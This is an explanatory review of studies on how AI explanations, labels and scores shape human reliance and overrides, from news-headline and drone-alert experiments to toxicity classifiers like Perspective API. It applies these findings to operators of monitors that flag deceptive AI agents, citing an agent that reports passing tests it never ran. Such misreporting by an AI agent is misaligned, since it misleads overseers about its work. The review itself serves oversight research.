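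Danry and colleagues also examined whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. For example, rating a headline about a city banning bicycles as true "because the city has a large transport budget" is invalid, since a city can have a large transport budget without banning bicycles. When the AI rated false headlines as true, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, which roughly cancels the 0.32 points that explanations had added. When the AI rated true headlines as false, validity made no significant difference. The evidence that people noticed bad reasoning therefore covers only one of the two kinds of error.

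People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were no better protected against false explanations, and when the headline was false, they were slightly more likely to believe one. Scores on a test of the tendency to think twice before answering made no significant difference.

The study also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this difference could appear even if the two kinds were equally persuasive. Anyone whose first rating was roughly right had much more room to move away from the truth than toward it. The researchers had also filtered GPT-3's output for relevance and quality, so the false explanations tested were close to the best of their kind.

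### Persuasive explanations from systems that are usually right

Most people who use AI at work have a system that is more accurate than chance and is not trying to deceive them. An explanation could still do harm by making people accept the system's occasional errors.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. They made 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners without expertise. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendations, and a third saw recommendations with written rationales.

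Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide in line with the AI's recommendations, especially when it advised rejecting a proposal. The AI's rationales increased this agreement, more so when they were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators used a coherent rationale as a shortcut for judging the proposal.

The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and that rationales brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes passages from a later version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, even though evaluators followed those more often.

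The later version attributes the difference to a loss of "productive overrides", in which an evaluator overrules a bad recommendation. Evaluators who saw a rationale relied on it instead of checking for themselves, and rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Wright gives no figures for the lost overrides, so the quoted passages support the direction of the effect but not its size. The panel's opinion is also a weaker standard than whether a proposal eventually worked.

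The errors were a particular problem for anyone running a monitor because they were likely to go unnoticed. Once evaluators reject a proposal, nobody has much reason to look at it again, just as nobody rereads a deceptive transcript after the monitor has passed it.

A larger online experiment varied the tone of the explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only these predictions, and the others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

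Neutral explanations most clearly increased people's reliance on the AI, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise as the explanations became more persuasive. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to increase it less, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. People who read these explanations also took longer to decide, even though the clock started only after the whole text had appeared.

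Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, even though people who saw explanations followed the system more often and it was usually right. An unplanned analysis may explain why. People who saw explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. People who saw only predictions were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

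Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. Twenty rounds of feedback may be too few to teach people when to distrust an explanation, but most operators are unlikely to get even that much, especially on the transcripts they approve.

### Explanations that helped people catch errors

Some experiments have found that explanations make people better at catching a machine's mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The students saw ChatGPT-5's answers to the questions, which the researchers had chosen so that six answers were right and four were wrong.

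| | AI's answer alone | Answer with AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Chose the correct answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Students with explanations did better on both kinds of question, and their overall accuracy was higher than the AI's 60%. Another group saw explanations by human experts and corrected 36.2% of the AI's errors, while a group that saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 35.0%.

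ChatGPT-5's explanations were unusual in that they included a sentence or two about each of the four possible answers. A student who doubted its choice could compare its reasons for that answer with what it wrote about the other three, and sometimes find the right answer among them.

The 47.5% recovery rate counts every student who ended up right on a question the AI got wrong, including those who would have failed it alone but solved it with the explanation's help. It is not an RSR, because the students did not answer before seeing the AI's choice. Even with the best support available, students missed most of the AI's errors.

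The recovery figures, 38 correct answers out of 80 against 22 out of 80, come from 20 students per group answering only four questions each, so one unusually helpful explanation could account for much of the gap. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The gain in accuracy is better supported, because they compared accuracy directly with that of each of the other groups.

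On visual puzzles, where people inferred the missing panel in a pattern, the benefit disappeared. Participants who read AI explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each option, though differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer to such puzzles raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Reading an explanation afterwards made the students more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

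In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can check a response against its sources, and inconsistent statements can't all be true.

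### Whether the reader can check the explanation

These results fit together fairly well if explanations help mainly when people can check them against the task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can see whether an explanation follows from the passage. Danry and colleagues' participants could notice that a reason did not support a verdict without knowing anything about the news story. However, participants in the SAL3 experiment could not determine by rereading whether it rained the next day, and those in Marusich and colleagues' experiment could not determine whether a student passed. The MIT Solve evaluators could check what a rationale claimed about a proposal, but not whether the proposal would succeed.

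Sadeghi and colleagues use the same idea to explain why earlier studies disagreed. When people can easily tell whether a machine is right, they either ignore its explanations or use them to find errors. When they can't, they look for other reasons to trust it, such as a plausible explanation.

But written explanations did not help with the visual puzzles, even though these also contain everything needed to solve them. This shows that it is not enough for an answer to be checkable in principle. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to translate the words back into shapes, which takes effort. Similarly, according to Sadeghi and colleagues' summary, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people over-rely on a machine when working through its explanation is about as hard as doing the task.

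Other differences between the studies could matter too. Cohen and colleagues paid for each correct answer, whereas Marusich and colleagues paid a flat $5 and Sadeghi and colleagues only raffled gift cards, so the students who answered the LSAT questions may have tried harder. Payment cannot fully explain the results, because people solving the visual puzzles were paid the same way and gained nothing from explanations. The quality of the explanations is harder to rule out. ChatGPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-3 or GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Kim and colleagues come closest to isolating ease of checking, because they compared responses with and without sources.

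If an explanation's effect depends on how easily the operator can check it, two explanations of the same alarm could have opposite effects. Given "The agent reports passing tests that it never ran", the operator can find the claim in the transcript and check it against a log. "The agent shows signs of deceptive intent" sounds just as informative but gives the operator nothing specific to check.

### From sentences to labels of one to three words

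The headline experiment gives the most direct evidence that very short texts can mislead people. The verdict "This is false" is about as long as a label, and it shifted beliefs considerably without any argument. People who reported more trust in AI were more affected by these bare false verdicts. A monitor that displays "deception: 0.97" also gives a verdict without a reason, so operators will probably respond to it too.

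None of these experiments measured the effect of attaching a word to a number. People in the groups without explanations still saw a readable verdict, such as "low risk of having a stroke", so the experiments measured only the effect of adding more words. The odds ratio of 2.18 from the SAL3 experiment, for example, does not measure the effect of adding a label to an unnamed signal.

A label also can't mislead people in some of the ways a sentence can. Langer and colleagues thought people at the photocopier responded to the form of a reason, which a label like "deception" doesn't have. A single word also can't tell the kind of coherent story that swayed the MIT Solve evaluators. These differences suggest that a labeled signal should resemble a recommendation without a rationale, and such recommendations helped those evaluators.

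A one-word label also lacks the protections that a fuller explanation can offer, because it has no argument, cited sources or internal contradictions for an operator to check. An operator who doubts the label "deception" can only go back to the transcript, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Explanations that highlight the features behind a verdict, and sentences that a model generates from another model's activations, give the operator more to check but can also mislead them in more ways.

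Labels also stay the same from one case to the next, whereas each new explanation may be wrong in a new way. An operator who sees "deception" on hundreds of transcripts, and later learns which agents were deceptive, could work out that the label is unreliable. But this requires feedback, and operators get little of it about transcripts that the signal did not flag.

Measuring the effect of a label would require an experiment that changes only the label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, but with labels that named the source of a score. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, told some that the score came from a human and others that it came from an AI, and recorded how the experts revised it. A version for safety monitors would show operators the same transcripts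 and numbers, with the signal labelled "deception", a plausible but wrong name such as "uncertainty", or an empty name such as "signal 12".

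## Feature explanations and overrides: an occupation classifier and drone intrusion alerts

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) ran an experiment that gave people identical verdicts from an AI and changed little except which words were highlighted as the reasons for them.

This kind of highlighting is a feature explanation, which shows people which inputs led to a verdict. Here, "feature" means an input to a classifier, such as a word or a sensor reading, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

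### Teachers, professors and highlighted words

The researchers recruited 600 people online and showed each of them 14 short biographies. Participants had to decide whether each biography described a professor or a teacher, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Each biography came with a classifier's prediction, which was right for eight of them and wrong for six.

Recruiters who search for candidates online face a similar task, and classifiers that do it for them tend to make errors that follow stereotypes. All six of the classifier's errors in the experiment were of this kind. It mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

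One group of participants saw only the verdicts. A second group also saw highlights from a model that could use only job-related words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". A third saw highlights from a model that could use only words associated with gender. These included "husband", "wife" and pronouns, but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". Colors showed which occupation each word pointed to and how strongly.

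Both models were simple enough for the highlights to reflect how they worked, so the experiment tested how operators responded to accurate explanations. The researchers also chose biographies on which the two models made the same prediction with similar confidence, so any difference between the second and third groups came from the highlighted words rather than the quality of the advice.

People who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related words. The difference was 4.5 percentage points, or a little more than one extra override for every two participants, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* People who saw gendered words overrode significantly more correct verdicts than people who saw no highlights, but not significantly more incorrect ones. People who saw job-related words overrode the fewest verdicts,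 and may have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw no highlights (*p* = 0.097).

Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be chance. The ratio of helpful to harmful overrides did not improve either. So the meaning of the highlighted words changed how often people overrode the AI, regardless of whether the AI was right.

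It was reasonable to distrust the model that used gendered words. On a much larger set of biographies, it scored 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the model that used job-related words scored 0.87. A participant who guessed that the gendered-word model was worse would have been right in general but wrong about these 14 biographies. Highlights also direct attention, so a reader drawn to "she" may pay less attention to "research". The experiment can't separate this effect from distrust.

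Responses to a questionnaire after the task give some support to the idea that distrust led people to override the AI. On a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair), people rated the AI 3.53 on average when they had seen job-related words and 2.54 when they had seen gendered ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52% of verdicts, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But people who gave lower ratings overrode more of both the correct and the incorrect verdicts, so a team that surveyed its operators would learn how often they were likely to override the system, but not whether those overrides were likely to be correct.

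### Fairer results without better judgment

Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates for men and women. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. They also mistook 58.9% of men teachers for professors, compared with 39.9% of women teachers, a gap of 19 points.

Gendered highlights cut the first gap to 9.7 points and narrowed the second. Job-related highlights widened both.

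The gaps narrowed because people who saw gendered words became more suspicious when the AI called a woman a teacher. They changed the answer to "professor" more often, whether or not she was one. They also mistook more male professors for teachers. The total number of errors stayed about the same, but the errors were split more equally between the men and women being classified.

The smaller gap is an improvement for anyone who wants men and women to bear the same risk of being misjudged, but it would mislead an employer who took it as proof that staff had learned to catch the AI's biased errors. The job-related words are more worrying because they made the same biased verdicts look legitimate. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by designing explanations that hide a system's use of gender.

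They suggest telling people directly how fair the system is to different groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a related idea on parole decisions, using explanations designed to expose racial bias in an AI's recommendations. Here too, people's decisions became fairer without clear evidence that they depended less on the AI, as the explanations had no significant effect on automation bias.

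### Three ways of showing a drone alert

Drones communicate over open radio links, which attackers can flood with traffic or use to send false signals. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, trained a classifier to detect such attacks from network and flight data. They then asked 57 people to audit the same 20 alerts, of which the classifier had judged 14 correctly and six incorrectly. They chose the alerts so that the classifier's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

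A third of the participants saw only the AI's prediction. Another third had a dashboard that showed how much each measurement had contributed to the prediction and which changes would reverse it. They could also edit the measurements and see how the prediction changed. The rest asked questions through a chat interface built on the language model Llama 3.1, which ran the same analyses and summarized the results in prose.

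Participants judged each alert before and after using their interface, so the researchers could calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

| | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces made people more accurate and more willing to accept good advice. But people also gave up more of their own correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and chat users kept only 11% of those answers. Chat users scored barely higher than the 0.70 they would have scored by accepting every AI verdict.

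Users' ratings of the interface did not reveal a problem. Chat users rated their explanations slightly more useful than dashboard users did (4.10 versus 3.90), and the two groups reported nearly equal trust in the system. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the AI's advice easier to accept, while the dashboard encouraged people to inspect the data.

### Why accuracy rose as people became worse at catching errors

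We can use the published averages to roughly reconstruct what participants did if we assume that they could only accept or reject each verdict. Rejecting a wrong verdict would then count as a correct answer.

Let *x* be the number of right verdicts that the average person accepted, and *y* the number of wrong ones. Agreement with the AI then covers *x* + *y* of the 20 alerts, and correct answers cover *x* + (6 − *y*). Subtracting the second from the first gives

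*y* = 3 + 10 × (agreement − accuracy)

For the chat group, this is 3 + 10 × (0.89 − 0.71), or 4.8 wrong verdicts accepted out of six.

| Average per person | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (of 6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Correct answers (of 20) | 12.4 | 14.8 | 14.2 |

Compared with people who saw the verdict alone, chat users gained 2.4 correct answers by accepting more right verdicts and lost 0.6 by accepting more wrong ones. Their accuracy rose because they deferred more to an AI that was right more than twice as often as it was wrong.

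The dashboard result is harder to interpret because its users rejected as many wrong verdicts as people without it, even though their RSR was only half as high. RSR covers only the errors that people had caught before they used the interface. Dashboard users may have gone on to accept some of these errors while catching others they had first missed, or the groups may have differed in their first answers. For the chat interface, both measures indicate that people were worse at catching errors.

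### When the monitor is rarely wrong

The balance changes when a monitor makes few errors but each one has serious consequences. Suppose a monitor issues 10,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and operators accept and reject its verdicts at the rates reconstructed from the drone experiment.

| | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts rejected (of 9,900) | 2,404 | 707 | 707 |
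| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 100) | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 92.2% | 92.1% |

Replacing the bare verdict with the chat interface raises accuracy by 17 percentage points but lets ten more errors through. If operators waste ten minutes investigating each correct verdict they reject, the chat interface saves about 283 hours. It is still the worse choice if a missed error does more harm than losing about 28 hours of work. A missed intrusion, or a deceptive agent that an operator has approved, could easily do more harm than that.

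The problem would be hard to detect from accuracy alone. Accuracy differs by only 0.1 percentage points between the chat interface and the dashboard, although operators accept ten more wrong verdicts with the chat interface. A safety team would need to count the wrong verdicts that operators accept, which is difficult because somebody has to find them first. One way to do this is to plant known errors among the real cases.

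The example may also overstate how well all three displays work. The AI in the experiment was wrong 30% of the time, which gave people reason to stay alert. Operators who see one error in a hundred verdicts would probably check less.

The experiment was small, with 19 people per group. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but didn't need any with drones or security. The researchers tested whether the three groups differed overall, but did not compare the dashboard directly with the chat interface. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, the fall in RSR from 0.57 to 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.29 and 0.11 could well be due to chance (*p* is roughly 0.15).

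The reported test statistics for reliance are also several times larger than is normal for 57 people whose results varied this much. The analysis may have counted repeated answers from one person as answers from different people. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that explanations can reduce self-reliance, but weak evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard.

### Security analysts

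An experiment with participants closer to real operators also found that the form of an explanation matters. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with an AI's help. Each person saw four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alert |
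|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 |

People read the written rationales quickly, and novices tended to trust them too much. This is consistent with the drone experiment, but prose cannot be the only problem, because the most accurate combination also included a written rationale. Participants had to open that rationale themselves, which may have encouraged them to read it with a question in mind. This is at best part of the reason, because chat users in the drone experiment also had to ask for their explanations.

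No group saw a verdict without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report RSR. Rajhans reports how often people changed their minds after reading an explanation (12% to 23% of the time), but not how many of those changes were from right to wrong. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design guidelines as preliminary.

In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) found that security analysts disagreed with an AI assistant quite often. The researchers built it for a university's security operations center, where analysts decide whether alerts are real attacks. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation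 in 69%.

Many of these disagreements arose because the analysts had information that the assistant lacked. For example, the assistant was unsure about 15 alerts involving a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed them as harmless because they knew students on the university network often set up such connections.

The analysts also wanted to see the evidence themselves. In its first four weeks, the assistant described its search results in words, and analysts used it on only three alerts. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original search results, analysts used it on 105 more over about two months. The language model could have invented a result in its text, but it could not produce the screenshots.

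However, almost all the disagreements went in the same direction. Analysts deleted 34 recommended actions and added none of their own. The study had no independent check on who was right, and analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant. The study shows that professionals will overrule an alarm they consider excessive, but it doesn't show whether they would catch an attack the AI had dismissed.

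### Call screeners who overrode bad scores

Experiments do not always find that people defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy and found that the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment covered errors of commission but not errors of omission.

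The strongest evidence that workers can avoid both kinds of error comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how the hotline's staff used a tool that had been showing them wrong scores.

Hotline workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal risk was 18 or higher, the tool flagged the case, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

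A technical fault then caused the tool to read some entries in families' records as zero. The label on the score still described what the tool was designed to estimate, but some scores were wrong, mostly by small amounts. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others.

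Workers also dismissed some false alarms. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though closing a flagged case required a supervisor's approval.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on missed risks. In a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalyzed the decisions, accounting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. They again found that workers caught many cases whose risk the tool had underestimated. Mistaken flags may have led workers to investigate cases that did not need it, but the data included only 41 such flags, too few to settle the question.

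The fault also affected some kinds of cases more than others, so families with underestimated scores may have differed from other families in ways that the researchers could not see. An override also doesn't prove that a worker recognized a bad score, because someone who heard an alarming report on the phone might have ordered an investigation whatever the score was.

That worker could make a good decision because the phone call supplied information missing from the score. Hotline workers could also consult the county's records directly, which still had the correct values for the entries that the tool had read as zero. They had time to look, and many had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these the likely reasons for the good results, although they could not test them separately. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would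 do as well.

Participants in the two experiments had few of these advantages. Those judging occupations had only the same short biography as the classifier and no special training. Those auditing drone alerts understood machine learning but were not required to know what an attack on a drone looks like. When the AI was wrong, participants had little independent evidence against it, or too little experience to recognize that evidence.

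The hotline tool also gave workers a score without any explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs could have helped or harmed. A worker who saw a zero next to "previous referrals" for a family with a long history might have noticed the fault. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which had allowed them to correct the score.

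## Toxicity scores shown to content moderators

Content moderators decide which comments stay on a website, often with the help of scores from a classifier. Since 2017 many sites have taken these scores from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A site sends in a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute it asks about, such as toxicity, insult, threat or identity attack. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times was among its users.

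Perspective API's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The label "toxicity" is therefore partly a claim about how readers react, which researchers can test by asking them.

### How annotators' answers become a score

Crowdsourced annotators labeled the training data. According to a copy of Google's documentation on the website of Apollo, a moderation tool, three to ten of them read each comment and marked whether it had a given attribute, such as toxicity. If six out of ten marked it as toxic, its training label was 0.6. The classifier learned to predict these labels from the text alone, with no information about who wrote a comment, whom it addressed or what came before it.

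The published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions let them mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A high score may therefore mean only that a comment is rude. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxicity may keep some readers in a discussion.

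The training method adds another ambiguity. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a later version of the classifier that learned by minimizing cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. If *y* is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic and *s* is the classifier's score, the error is

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

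For a group of comments that the classifier cannot distinguish, the average error is lowest when *s* equals the average of *y*. A score of 0.5 could therefore come from comments that divide readers evenly, or from a mixture in which everyone finds half the comments toxic and nobody objects to the rest. A moderator who sees 0.5 can't tell whether the comment is controversial or the classifier has failed to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

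### Reading a probability as a severity

Google's documentation says that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. A GitHub user quoted this passage and asked whether scores from Detoxify, a similar open-source tool, were also probabilities or showed "the extent of the toxicity". The reply was that they were probabilities.

A moderator who reads 0.8 as "80% toxic" mistakes a probability for a measure of severity, and may review comments in the wrong order. Suppose ten out of ten readers find "you're an idiot" toxic, but only five recognize a veiled threat against someone's children. A perfect classifier would give the insult 1.0 and the threat 0.5, so a moderator working from the highest score down would deal with the insult first. The separate "severe toxicity" attribute doesn't solve this problem, because its score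 is also a probability.

Some developers and researchers have mistaken Perspective's scores for measures of severity. A tutorial on the web development site CSS-Tricks says that a comment with "50% toxicity" gets a score of 0.5. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) states that a higher score means a more toxic text. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) correctly describes the scores as perceived likelihoods, but then uses them to sort its test material by severity. Perspective's home page may have encouraged the confusion by showing the score as a percentage. The mistake is often harmless, since worse comments probably offend more people, but it matters for threats that only some readers recognize.

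### Whether readers agree with the probability

The official reading of the score also has problems. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only 50% of participants agreed. Even when participants agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult, so narrower labels don't remove the disagreement.

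Researchers disagree about whether the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of comments scored 0.8 are toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) says that Jigsaw calibrated the scores and that researchers can treat them as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted them on data in which half the comments were toxic. Both accounts could be true, because a score calibrated on such data would be too high on a site where toxic comments are rarer.

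If we treat every comment as simply toxic or not, and *q* is the share of a site's comments that are toxic, Bayes' theorem converts a score *s* from the balanced data into

*sq* / [*sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.8 then corresponds to a probability of about 31%, and a score of 0.9 to 50%. The second figure matches Kumar and colleagues' result, but the balanced data may not explain that result, because their participants also used a different rating scale from Jigsaw's annotators and may have had different standards.

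### Identity terms and African American English

Perspective's signal also responded to words that often appear in abuse but are not abusive themselves. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Jigsaw's own researchers, reported that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

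They traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A classifier that treated the word as a sign of abuse would have been right more often than wrong during training, but it would have been wrong when someone simply used the word to describe himself.

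Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with African American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, 95%.

They also trained their own classifiers on two public collections of tweets that annotators had labeled for abuse. One classifier wrongly called 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white speakers. The other wrongly called tweets abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5% for the same two groups. These rates assume the annotators' labels were right, so they leave out any harmless tweets that the annotators had marked as offensive.

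These two classifiers had the large error rates, and the evidence about Perspective is more mixed. Its toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labeled collections, but at only 0.06 on a random sample of tweets. That last correlation was statistically significant, but too weak to show that Perspective treated everyday tweets in the dialect very differently.

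Some of the bias came from the question that annotators answered. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 when people saw only the text and 0.44 when they also saw a note about the dialect. A classifier trained on the second set of answers would produce different scores under the same label.

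### Repairs, silent updates and shutdown

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the bias by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the affected identity terms. They tested the classifier on sentences that differed only in the identity term. The variation in false alarm rates between terms fell by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, which is good evidence that the imbalance was part of the cause.

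Jigsaw continued to work on the problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced better measures of bias and a large new test set, and the company ran a public competition to reduce bias. Lees and colleagues trained their multilingual classifier on 38 million labeled records and tested it for bias in 12 languages. It did fairly well on most identity terms, but for some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", it ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones containing the word no more often than chance.

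Outside tests also found that bias remained or varied between languages. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in American news, partly because it reacted to identity terms common there. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a harmless comment in which the writer offers his story "as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

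Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without letting users keep using an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that used a newer version to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, cutting the number labeled toxic by 49%. The update may have improved the classifier, but a team that had checked the label "toxicity" against the old signal would have had to check it again, and might not have known that the classifier had changed.

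Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it.

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use after the service ends, because other classifiers were trained on its data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares seven classifiers, three of which were trained on Jigsaw's comments. Two of these are versions of Detoxify, which usually has a threshold of 0.6. The third model's usual threshold is 0.5, so if it and Detoxify both scored a comment 0.55, only the third model would flag it.

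### Hazard categories for language models

Companies now use similar classifiers to screen what people type into language models and what the models write back. Amazon Web Services sells one, and its documentation, *Score definitions*, lists five kinds of harmful content: hate, violence, insults, sexual content and misconduct. The classifier gives text a "severity score" for each category, which measures how strongly the text matches the category rather than how sure the classifier is.

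This avoids the confusion with probability, but "severity" is still a loose name, because a playground insult could match the criteria for insults perfectly and do little harm. The newer version of Google Cloud's text moderation service reports a probability for every category and a separate severity for some. A moderator who switched between services would need to know which one each score measures, because a 0.8 for "insult" looks the same in both cases.

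Other products differ in who defines the categories. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and the company can change the underlying model without changing the model's name. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are public, customers write the definitions into a prompt, so they can make a label such as "hate" fit their own policy. But two companies using the same model and label may then be measuring different things.

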